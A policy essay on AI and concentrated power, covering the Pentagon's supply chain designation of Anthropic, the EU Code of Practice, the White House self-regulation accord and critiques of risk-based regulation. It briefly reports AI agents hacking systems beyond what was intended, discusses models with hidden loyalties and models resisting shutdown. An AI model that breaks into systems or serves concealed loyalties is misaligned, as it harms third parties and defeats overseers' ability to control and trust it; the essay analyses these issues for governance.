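Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

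The following events come from the court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors' work for the Pentagon, so they extend well beyond the original contract.

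Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In August a federal judge in Northern California ruled for the company and called the designation before her court "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*; ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

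Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The department's main reason is practical. Eastman (2026), writing from a viewpoint sympathetic to the Pentagon in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, says the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. There is also a democratic argument, which is that Americans elect the president who appoints the Secretary of War and elect the Congress that decides what is lawful, but they don't elect Amodei. Cotra also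 thinks private companies should not have the power of nation states, though she was writing about a much more powerful company than today's Anthropic.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company later argued more broadly in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that a company is hostile or acting in bad faith. Anthropic also argues that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that if the ruling stands, other American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

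The department could have stopped buying Claude, and it is hard to object to that, because a customer doesn't have to accept a supplier's terms. The dispute is over the label, which also restricts what other companies may use in their work for the Pentagon. In Pettit's terms, the question for the courts is whether the secretary can do this to a company at will and with impunity, or must justify it to someone.

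*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls the dispute a "warning shot". It shows a state and a company both claiming the right to decide what military AI may do. But Hegseth asked for lawful uses, not for AI that would obey illegal orders, which is what Forethought fears most. The dispute was also public, and the government lost in one court. The other, an appeals court, was slow. It ruled more than three weeks after 2 September, when the 180 days for removing Claude would have run out.

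Unlike a soldier, who can judge a particular order when it arrives, Anthropic ruled out whole categories of use in advance. The department could also look for another supplier, which is easier than replacing an army that refuses to march. Company rules might slow down a leader who wanted to use AI for repression, but they would stop that leader only if every capable supplier had similar rules and stuck to them under pressure.

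### What stands in the way

Governments can usually stop companies because they have courts, police and armies. In June 2026, for example, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models. This authority is a good reason to doubt that a chief executive could seize power alone in the near future, but it doesn't protect against a head of government, acting alone or with the company.

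A government may also choose not to use its authority. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), who criticizes the arrangement in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, writes that it recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. The government that punished Anthropic over two contract terms left the industry largely to supervise itself, which suggests that its aims for AI companies matter as much as its power over them.

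A commenter on Cotra's essay, posting as Linch, thought governments were more likely to take over AI companies, partly or completely, than to lose to them. The executive branch might then control how developers train the most advanced models and when they release them. If so, a government that restrained the companies would itself hold the capabilities that made them dangerous.

Competition also offers protection, because when several companies have similarly capable models, none has exclusive access to the best AI, and one company's model could help expose hidden loyalties in another's. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be considerably more dangerous. But Cotra doubts that anyone could deliberately keep several companies evenly matched, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe.

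Competition between companies does less to restrain a president. If he can buy AI systems to replace soldiers from five suppliers, each supplier has some reason to make its systems as obedient as he wants. The LessWrong essay adds that automation shifts power away from workers even if nobody gains a decisive lead. Ten competing companies could leave citizens with as little bargaining power as one would.

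Armed forces adopt new technology slowly and have good reason to be cautious about weapons that choose their own targets. Forethought expects careful testing but fears that generals will cut it short if a rival power seems to be pulling ahead. This caution gives legislators and inspectors time, and it is probably the best reason not to expect a robot-backed coup soon. It protects less well against people outside the armed forces. A military that still depends on older equipment could be more exposed to a small group with much better AI, and outsiders could also gain power through surveillance and propaganda without the army adopting any new technology.

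Ordinary people will have AI as well. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder to hide. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines citizens using agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, though he also describes a second scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*. People can act on better information by voting or refusing to work, but it would help them much less if their votes no longer counted and nobody needed their work.

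Lastly, anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that its agents had visited government websites in ways it had not expected, and a plotter would be trusting much more capable systems with his life. Forethought accepts that people would be less likely to attempt a coup with AI that was obviously unreliable, but it worries about AI that only appears loyal. A plotter might overthrow a government with such AI and then lose power to it, which would not help the country.

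Hidden loyalties make it harder for a plotter to trust the AI he relies on. If a company can conceal whom its models serve, a president who fills his army with them cannot be sure that they serve him, and the company's chief executive cannot be sure that an employee or a foreign spy hasn't already made them loyal to someone else. Forethought therefore thinks that even powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards, such as independent audits for secret loyalties, as long as none of them knows who would end up in control.

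## What do today's risk rules say about concentrated power?

The EU's Code of Practice lists "risks from concentration of power" as one of many examples that developers of the most advanced models should consider when they identify risks, but it is not one of the four risks they must always assess. American rules and proposals mostly concern catastrophes, such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking. None of these rules limits how many people can depend on one company, although some require companies to explain their decisions to outsiders.

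### Bans, tiers and systemic risk

The AI Act regulates most AI systems according to what people use them for. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and barely regulates low-risk systems.

The Act's bans come closest to limiting power directly. One prohibits social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or character and treats them unfairly as a result. A city could not avoid this ban by showing that its scores were accurate or that few people had complained. In Pettit's terms, the ban removes a capacity to interfere, whereas most of the Act tries to make interference less harmful.

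The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

General-purpose models have separate rules based on systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of its reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the businesses and products that build on a model.

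Parts of this definition fit concentrated power fairly well. The phrase "society as a whole" is very broad, and a company with hundreds of millions of users has reach. But the definition also links the risk to high-impact capabilities, and a company can gain a great deal of power over people with a model that isn't especially capable.

### One phrase in an appendix

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must find another way to comply with the EU AI Act. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass this threshold within a few years.

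Every provider must assess four specified risks:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse.
2. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
3. Cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
4. Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

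The provider must also draw up its own list of risks. It starts from five broad types of risk, which match the harms in Article 3(65), and from a long sentence of examples in Appendix 1.1. Concentration of power comes near the end of that sentence, after privacy, the environment and animal welfare, and in the same clause as illegal and hateful content. The Code does not define concentration of power. Providers "will draw upon" the examples, so they must consider them, but they decide which ones amount to a systemic risk.

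The specified risks include power only as something a model might seek for itself. Loss of control covers a model that resists shutdown and gathers resources, but not one that faithfully helps its owner gather them. The same distinction separates an AI takeover from an AI-enabled coup.

The harmful manipulation category covers more of the risk from concentrated power. Its definition focuses on personalised targeting and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, so it could apply to a chatbot with hidden political instructions, like the one Velez and colleagues built, if the chatbot were powerful enough. But the definition requires somebody to distort people's behaviour or beliefs, so a company that could do this but doesn't would have nothing to assess under this heading.

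The difference is easier to see if one imagines several things that could happen with the same popular AI agent.

| What happens | Where it belongs in the Code |
|---|---|
| Criminals use the agent to break into hospital computers | Cyber offence, which every provider must assess |
| The agent keeps spending money and nobody can stop it | Loss of control, if the failure is serious enough |
| The company secretly tunes the agent to favour a political party | Harmful manipulation, if the effect is large enough |
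| Millions of people come to depend on the agent, and it behaves well | Concentration of power, if the provider decides that this is a systemic risk |

### The fight over the drafts

The Code's third draft, from March 2025, was weaker. It put risks to fundamental rights in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's rights group 5Rights, protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They argued that the draft had turned a duty to investigate risks into "an optional risk selection process" run by the companies.

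They also objected that if a provider left a risk off its list, outside assessors would not examine it either, and the provider could decline to share information about it with businesses that built on the model.

The drafters had defended the change partly by arguing that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled safety frameworks they already used. They also thought harm to people's rights arose more clearly in finished products, so the makers of those products were better placed to deal with it. The signatories replied that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even when other companies have duties of their own.

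The signatories' reply seems right about concentrated power. A bank can check whether its own loan software treats applicants fairly, but it cannot see how many other banks rely on the same model, while the model's provider can.

The deepest disagreement was over the phrase "high-impact capabilities". The drafters took it to mean that a systemic risk must come from what the most advanced models can do. Legislators from several parties, who had helped negotiate the Act, had already rejected this reading in a letter to the Commission, and *Civil society's urgent warning* repeats their argument. A model can qualify for the stricter rules because of its capabilities or an equivalent impact. They argued that once it qualifies, its provider must deal with the whole range of systemic risks, with no need to narrow that range further.

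The critics got part of what they wanted. The final text includes fundamental rights and society as a whole among the five types of risk that providers must start from, but it keeps the capability test as an essential characteristic of every systemic risk. The signatories were also fighting for children's safety and fundamental rights, and they did not mention concentration of power in their letter. Concentration of power is listed in the appendix, although it was not the main cause of either side.

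### An agent that half a country uses

Suppose 20 million of a country's 40 million adults use one company's agent for most of their shopping and news. The company also built the agent's underlying model. The agent works well and nobody has hacked it. The company has broken no law, takes no commissions and favours no political party, though it could start taking commissions or favouring a party next week. Shops rewrite their product pages and newspapers rewrite their headlines to suit the agent.

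The Code covers providers of models, not providers of AI systems such as agents. Because this company provides both, it must consider how the model behaves inside the agent. If it had rented the model from another company, the duties would fall on that company, which might know far less about what the agent's users do. A company with a modest model and an enormous audience might also fall outside the Code, unless regulators designated its model because of its impact.

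The company then lists the risks that could stem from its model. A conscientious risk team reads Appendix 1.1 and includes "concentration of power". A less willing team might argue that people depend on the agent because it comes installed on every new phone, so the risk stems from a business deal rather than the model. This argument is weakened by another part of the appendix, which lists the number of users and the provider's distribution strategy as possible sources of systemic risk.

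Next, the risk must have all three essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2.1, which follow the wording of Article 3(65). The company would struggle to deny that the risk can spread along the value chain, because thousands of shops and publishers now reach their customers through the agent. With 20 million users, it would also struggle to deny a significant impact on the EU market, though it might succeed if the agent were used only in a country the size of Malta.

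The case is most likely to fall outside the rules because of the capabilities requirement. Comparing prices and summarising the news doesn't take the best model in the world. If an open-weight model could do the job nearly as well, the company can argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Officials could answer that people will only trust an agent that plans and uses other software reliably, and that the appendix lists acting autonomously and using tools among the capabilities that matter. That answer gets weaker every year, because the risk becomes less specific to the frontier as cheaper models catch up, even while the company's hold on its users grows.

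Appendix 1.2.2 would help the officials a little. It lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, including growing with a model's reach and being very hard to reverse. This risk has both, but they cannot make up for a missing essential feature.

If the risk remains under consideration, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code permits anything from a detailed probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate". A company with satisfied users and no accidents could honestly defend a low score. This reflects a larger problem with methods based on harm, which isn't limited to this Code.

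The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, it might decide that dependence on an agent is acceptable as long as people can delete the agent, then find that they can and accept the risk. It would have to justify this criterion and leave a safety margin, but it would still be judging itself against a criterion it chose.

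Even a company that judged the risk unacceptable would find little guidance on what to do. It could withdraw the model or restrict its sale, but that would inconvenience 20 million people. The European Commission's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and giving access only to vetted users. None of these would help a newspaper that depends on the agent for readers. Letting people take their history to a rival agent would help more. The Code doesn't rule that out, but it isn't one of the examples.

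This case would not trigger the reporting rules that apply after launch either, because there has been no incident to report. Providers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a death within 10. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

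The EU's AI Office could still notice the omission, because the company must send it a report before releasing the model. The report must describe how the company searched for risks of all five types, so an official could see that concentration of power had dropped out and ask why. The company must update the report if the way people use the model changes materially, and at least every six months if the model is among its most capable. Providers must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they draw up their lists of risks, so the office could tell them to take dependence seriously without waiting for a new law.

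It may not have enough people to do this. The chairs thought that the office's AI safety unit should grow to 100 staff. They also found that nobody there had time to follow developments at the frontier, and recommended that the unit hire people for that job.

### What the Code does restrain

Other parts of the Code limit providers' freedom more than its treatment of concentration suggests. A provider must tell the AI Office which principles its model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The provider must also hand over the system prompt. If a company wrote a political slant into these instructions before release, the AI Office would have the text.

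This is a real check on the hidden rules that a provider can impose on every user, but officials see far more than the public does. Providers publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A quick change to the system prompt, like the one that made Grok bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations, might not be material enough to require a new report.

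The Code also protects some of the people who might expose a company. Providers must give independent evaluators free access to their models, and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules on responsible testing. Providers normally cannot delay publication of a security finding by more than 30 business days. Employees who report systemic risks to the authorities have similar protection against dismissal and lawsuits, although the Code's chairs thought whistleblower law still had gaps.

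Two provisions bear on the seizures of power that Forethought describes. Providers must guard their models against insiders, and the Code's glossary gives senior management as an example of people who might be a threat. But these precautions are meant to prevent theft, leaks and unauthorised access, so they may not cover a chief executive who has permission to use the model and orders employees to make it secretly loyal to him.

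The other provision requires a provider to explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model. An official in Brussels might learn from this that a foreign defence ministry had demanded a change. However, providers may black out parts of their reports when national security law requires it, and those could well be the parts describing such a demand.

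### Company frameworks and state laws

Providers also have their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. These mainly track whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could automate AI research. *Civil society's urgent warning* judged that only one of the frameworks the Code's drafters had cited as precedents made a serious attempt to address human rights and child abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. That was in early 2025, and companies often revise these documents.

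In Cotra's scenario, a company's path to dominance begins when AI takes over AI research and turns a lead of a few months into one of years. A framework that measures AI's ability to automate AI research would give some warning of this, even if companies track it for other reasons. But the usual response to finding this capability is to add security and safeguards, which would not stop the company from using its lead.

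Two state laws on frontier models, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, rely on definitions of catastrophic harm. They are a poor fit for the shopping agent, because applying them would mean arguing that a product with 20 million satisfied customers causes catastrophic harm.

Such laws can still help people hold a company accountable after something goes wrong. OpenAI faces a class action over a July 2026 incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the plaintiffs rely on California's anti-hacking law. They also cite the state's frontier AI act to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they win, companies would find it harder to deny responsibility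 for what their agents do.

Most state legislatures have focused on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. Rules on automated decisions may do more for a rejected job applicant than a law about catastrophes, because they address the relationship between the applicant and whoever assesses them.

### The White House commitments

The commitment that Donald Trump signed with AI executives on 29 September 2026 is a two-page accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

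1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems by accident.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
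4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Like the accord, the EU's Code recommends a board committee, internal checks and outside assurance. The main difference is that the Code gives the AI Office a detailed report on each model, while under the accord the auditor's findings may go no further than the company's own directors. At a company such as Meta, where the founder controls most of the votes, he has the final say over who those directors are.

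The accord created no new legal duties, and Trump said the companies understood they had to police themselves. Asked about misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and enforces competition law. Of these agencies, the FTC would have the most to do with a company that dominated shopping or news.

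Supporters see the accord as a sensible first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions open. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also described it as a start. The text mentions that Congress might later turn the four steps into law.

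The sceptics include Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans. Rugaber and colleagues also report that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

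OpenAI's record supports the sceptics. Görgen writes that the company learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system. It told the government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. Days later, it left the case out of a list of incidents it published alongside its own rules for reporting them. A board committee might have handled this better, but Australians would still have had to rely on OpenAI's directors to care about their health system.

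Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also been planning a joint standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would help decide how companies report incidents, but nobody has explained how it would fit with the accord.

The government has not been very open either. Forlini (2026) reported in August, in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that it has developed a voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release but does not plan to publish it. Only selected companies know the details. Secrecy may be reasonable for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, since publishing the questions could help people cheat or do harm. But it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials apply the same standard to a company they like and to one they have quarrelled with, such as Anthropic.

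At the signing, Trump said that a committee of about 10 people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president, JD Vance, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. A group like this could restrain companies, but it would be poorly suited to restraining the president, who appoints most of its members.

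### Congress and the states

Members of Congress have drafted stronger rules, but their bill would weaken state regulation. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

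Overriding state laws in this way is called pre-emption. Under the draft's wording, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious candidates for pre-emption because they regulate companies that develop frontier models. State rules on how employers or landlords use AI might survive, since they regulate use. Much would depend on how courts separated development from use when one company both builds a model and runs the agent.

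Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block models would give officials far more leverage over AI companies than anything in the White House accord. Whether it protected the public from concentrated power would depend on how the law defined "unsafe" and whether companies could challenge a decision in court. If "unsafe" meant likely to cause a catastrophe, the definition would not cover the shopping agent.

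The companies have some influence over these definitions. Görgen reports that on the day before the White House signing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei brought John Thune, the Senate majority leader, suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers need technical advice, and Amodei has argued for tighter rules than most of his rivals want. But loan applicants and newspaper publishers, who would benefit most from a broader definition of harm, are less likely to get a meeting with Thune.

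At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed new legislation, so no federal law had overridden or replaced the states' laws on frontier models. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had already made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete.

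## Why is power hard to handle as a risk?

Lawmakers could write a definition of "unsafe" that covered the popular shopping agent. Some critics of risk-focused regulation think this would not be enough, because even a well-executed risk assessment cannot capture power. If they are right, governments need another kind of law. Other critics object only to how regulators assess risk today, and if they are right, regulators can improve their methods instead.

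### A company that has never cut anyone off

A hypothetical company, Harbour, supplies an AI model that 1,000 small businesses use to take bookings. Harbour has never closed an account, but its contract lets it close any account immediately, without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Moving to another supplier takes months, so losing the model would cost a business about £50,000.

To estimate the expected harm, a risk assessor multiplies the probability of each bad event by its severity and adds up the results:

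expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Each p is the chance that Harbour cuts off a particular customer this year, and each s is what that customer would lose. If the assessor puts the chance at one in 100,000 for every customer, the sum is:

1,000 × 0.00001 × £50,000 = £500

That comes to 50p per customer. Suppose another supplier also has 1,000 customers, who can appeal against its decisions and leave whenever they like. Its service breaks down one afternoon a month, which costs each customer £20 each time and all of them together £240,000 a year. A regulator that ranked companies by expected harm would inspect the unreliable supplier and leave Harbour alone.

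Yet Harbour dominates all 1,000 of its customers in Pettit's sense, at least over their bookings, because it could interfere at will and with impunity. If the assessor trusted Harbour more and halved the probability, the expected harm would fall to £250, but Harbour could still do everything it could before.

A defender of the risk approach would reply that the assessor has miscalculated. Harbour's past restraint is weak evidence of what a new owner might do. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone buys the company and closes every account, the expected harm is £1 million a year. The assessor has also left out harm that is already happening. If 100 customers each give up a product worth £10,000 a year because it might annoy Harbour, that is another £1 million a year, and calculating it doesn't require guessing at probabilities.

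This reply works for many real cases. But nobody knows whether the chance of a hostile takeover is 2 per cent or 0.02 per cent, so an assessor who makes up a number can get almost any answer. Fry argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome.

Even if the risks could be measured perfectly, people would still disagree about how to regulate power. Suppose that Harbour's owner is trustworthy and its customers never worry. An independent appeals panel that cost £20,000 a year would prevent at most £500 of expected harm, so a regulator who compared costs with benefits would reject it. Pettit's followers would want the panel anyway. They would also prefer it to a sincere promise from Harbour, although the promise might reduce the expected harm just as much. Risk-focused regulation is therefore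 limited in principle, but only for people who believe that unused power wrongs those who live under it. On Berlin's view of freedom, £500 may be about the right value for the panel's benefit.

### Products, models and markets

Suppose Harbour gave its model to a company that had twenty close rivals and whose customers could switch to one of them in a day. The new company would have far less power over its customers than Harbour does, but every safety test would produce the same results because the model would be the same.

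Most AI rules assess a product or a model, while power depends on how people and companies relate to each other. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* describes how harms such as discrimination and market distortion result from interactions between models, data, business incentives and users, none of which has to be a problem on its own. Companies also adapt to regulators' categories. A company that faces heavy duties for a high-risk system might split it into parts or describe it differently, without making its customers any better off.

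Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, finds a related gap in the EU's AI Act. The Act addresses systemic risk in models, but people encounter systems built on those models. A system that creates a systemic risk may escape close oversight unless it falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The Act also sorts general-purpose models into only two groups, those that pose systemic risk and those that don't. Carey thinks this departs from the Act's own principle of matching the rules to the level of risk.

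The best reply is that regulators can assess a larger unit, such as everyone who depends on Harbour, or all the hiring models in use, as Bone and colleagues did with ten of them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* rejects this kind of reply, arguing that no refinement can make risk-based governance suit a complex system. But it also recommends mapping who depends on whom, simulating a policy's effects before adopting it, and revising the policy as evidence comes in, all of which a careful risk regulator could do. The paper does not test its claim that better assessment must fail, so the choice of unit looks like a fault of present practice.

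### Dignity, autonomy and the presumption of use

A wider assessment still has to deal with harms that nobody knows how to measure. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI*, a 2023 law review article, gives the fullest legal critique on this point. Some privacy harms, such as identity theft, are easy to observe and count, but harm to someone's dignity or autonomy is not. An early draft of the AI Act required companies to test high-risk systems against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could do that for a loss of autonomy.

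Risk assessments may leave out harms that are hard to measure. In one example she cites, America's nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk. Measurement can also make a policy decision look scientific. When regulators had to judge from animal studies how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat, they settled on a factor of one hundred to convert the results to humans, which was partly a policy decision. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this a "science charade". An AI company would be doing something similar if it declared that dependence on its agent was acceptable until 60 per cent of a country's adults used it.

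Kaminski also objects that risk regulation usually presumes that people will use the technology. She borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from fellow legal scholar Jessica Eaglin to describe the habit of trying to fix a system without first asking whether anyone should use it. For example, a regulator might make a hiring model less biased against older applicants. The employer would then have a better tool for judging applicants, but they would still have no say in how it judged them. Risk regulation also tends to prevent harm without compensating the people it fails to protect. This matters for power because suing a company is one way to hold it accountable.

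Kaminski herself supplies much of the best reply. American law bans new medicines and nuclear reactors until regulators consider them safe enough, and she counts these bans as risk regulation too. Assessors can describe a harm in words when it is hard to quantify. Under a US environmental law, agencies must publish an assessment before a project begins, largely so that the public can argue about it. She attributes part of the problem to "regulatory myopia", meaning that lawmakers keep choosing the same few tools. The presumption of use and the lack of compensation are therefore faults in how risk regulation is practised.

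Measurement is a harder problem. Experts could agree to call a loss of autonomy "severe", but a regulator still would not know how much autonomy people should give up for more convenient shopping. Somebody has to make that judgement, and the people affected may want a say in it.

### Companies that assess themselves

At present, companies often decide what counts as a risk. Carey argues that the AI Act leaves them to decide much of what systemic risk means in practice. A provider whose model exceeds the Act's computing threshold can also argue that the model's characteristics should exempt it. Kaminski also worries about private standards bodies, because the draft Act left them to settle contested questions about fairness and rights.

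Self-assessment is a bigger problem for power than for most other risks. A company has selfish reasons to stop criminals from using its model to make a biological weapon, because the disaster might ruin it, but it has no such reason to stop customers from becoming dependent. Harbour's investors would be pleased to learn that its customers need months to leave. An employee who reported this as a danger would be asking Harbour to treat its main commercial advantage as a defect.

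But companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as how many users have another supplier, so excluding them would make the assessment worse. The idea of risk doesn't require a company to have the final word, and the usual answer is to let companies assess the risk first and have others check. Fry describes three "lines of defence" in Australian financial regulation. Business managers identify and assess the risks they take, independent specialists challenge them, and a third group reports to the board every year on whether everyone followed the rules. Meat inspectors also don't leave the decision to the farmer.

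If the decision moves to a government, the official who decides what counts as a risk has power too. According to Fry, any risk-based system has to define who or what is at risk. In meat safety, that means the health of the people who eat the meat. When Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the thing at risk was the Pentagon's own operations, and the label let him restrict what other companies could use. Independent assessment therefore works only if somebody can challenge the assessor.

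### Harm without a victim

Some effects of AI are too thinly spread for anyone to complain about. Suppose people make 10 million purchases a month through a shopping agent, at an average of £30, and the agent sends 2 per cent of them to large sellers when small shops would have been equally good choices. That moves £6 million in sales a month, or an average of £300 for each shop if there are 20,000 small shops. The shoppers get equally good products at the same price, the agent's provider breaks no law, and a shopkeeper who has a slow month has no reason to suspect the agent.

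*Collective Societal Risks*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that EU rules mostly respond to illegal conduct or clear harm to individuals. Lawful ranking and recommendation can influence behaviour and markets gradually, without giving a regulator an incident or culprit to pursue. The agency is also concerned about trade. A foreign manufacturer might pay no tariff and meet every product standard, but sell nothing in Europe because the algorithms people shop with never show its goods.

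This is a better argument against relying on lawsuits than against risk regulation. A lawsuit usually requires a victim and a cause, while a risk assessor can study a whole population. In *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a Lawfare summary of her argument, Kaminski says risk regulation seems in many ways a good fit for AI because the harms tend to be large-scale, hard to trace and sometimes still in the future. Kommerskollegium wants officials to use the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, more effectively, with better access to data and stronger supervision, and doesn't ask for new legislation. The neglect of collective harm therefore comes mainly from how risk regulation is applied.

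Adding up the effects creates a problem that better data would not solve. The £6 million that small shops lose goes to large sellers, so a regulator who subtracts gains from losses gets zero. Kaminski warns that risk analysis can dismiss even immense harm to individuals if the benefits to everyone else are large enough. A regulator could record the shops' losses separately, but would still have to decide how much they matter, and knowing their probability and severity would not settle that.

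### The right to decide

A company can cause no harm and still have no right to the power it holds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes how well an AI system performs from whether people accept the authority behind it. Legitimacy in this sense is the widespread belief among people subject to power that whoever holds it is using it rightfully.

Abiri uses the example of social media, which gave vast numbers of people new ways to speak and organise, yet led many of them to ask why a handful of companies should set the rules. Meta responded by creating its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. The board can make moderation less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta having so much control over public debate.

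A risk assessment doesn't establish whether anyone gave a company the power it holds. If a company's agent chooses the news for 20 million people and every audit finds it harmless, the audits show only that the company does the job safely. Residents of a town with a self-appointed mayor would likewise have reason to want an election, even if the buses ran perfectly.

Risk rules might nonetheless add some legitimacy. Abiri suggests that published rules and formal risk tiers can make AI governance look less arbitrary, and cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang on public opinion in China. They found that legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made people see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship, though fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect.

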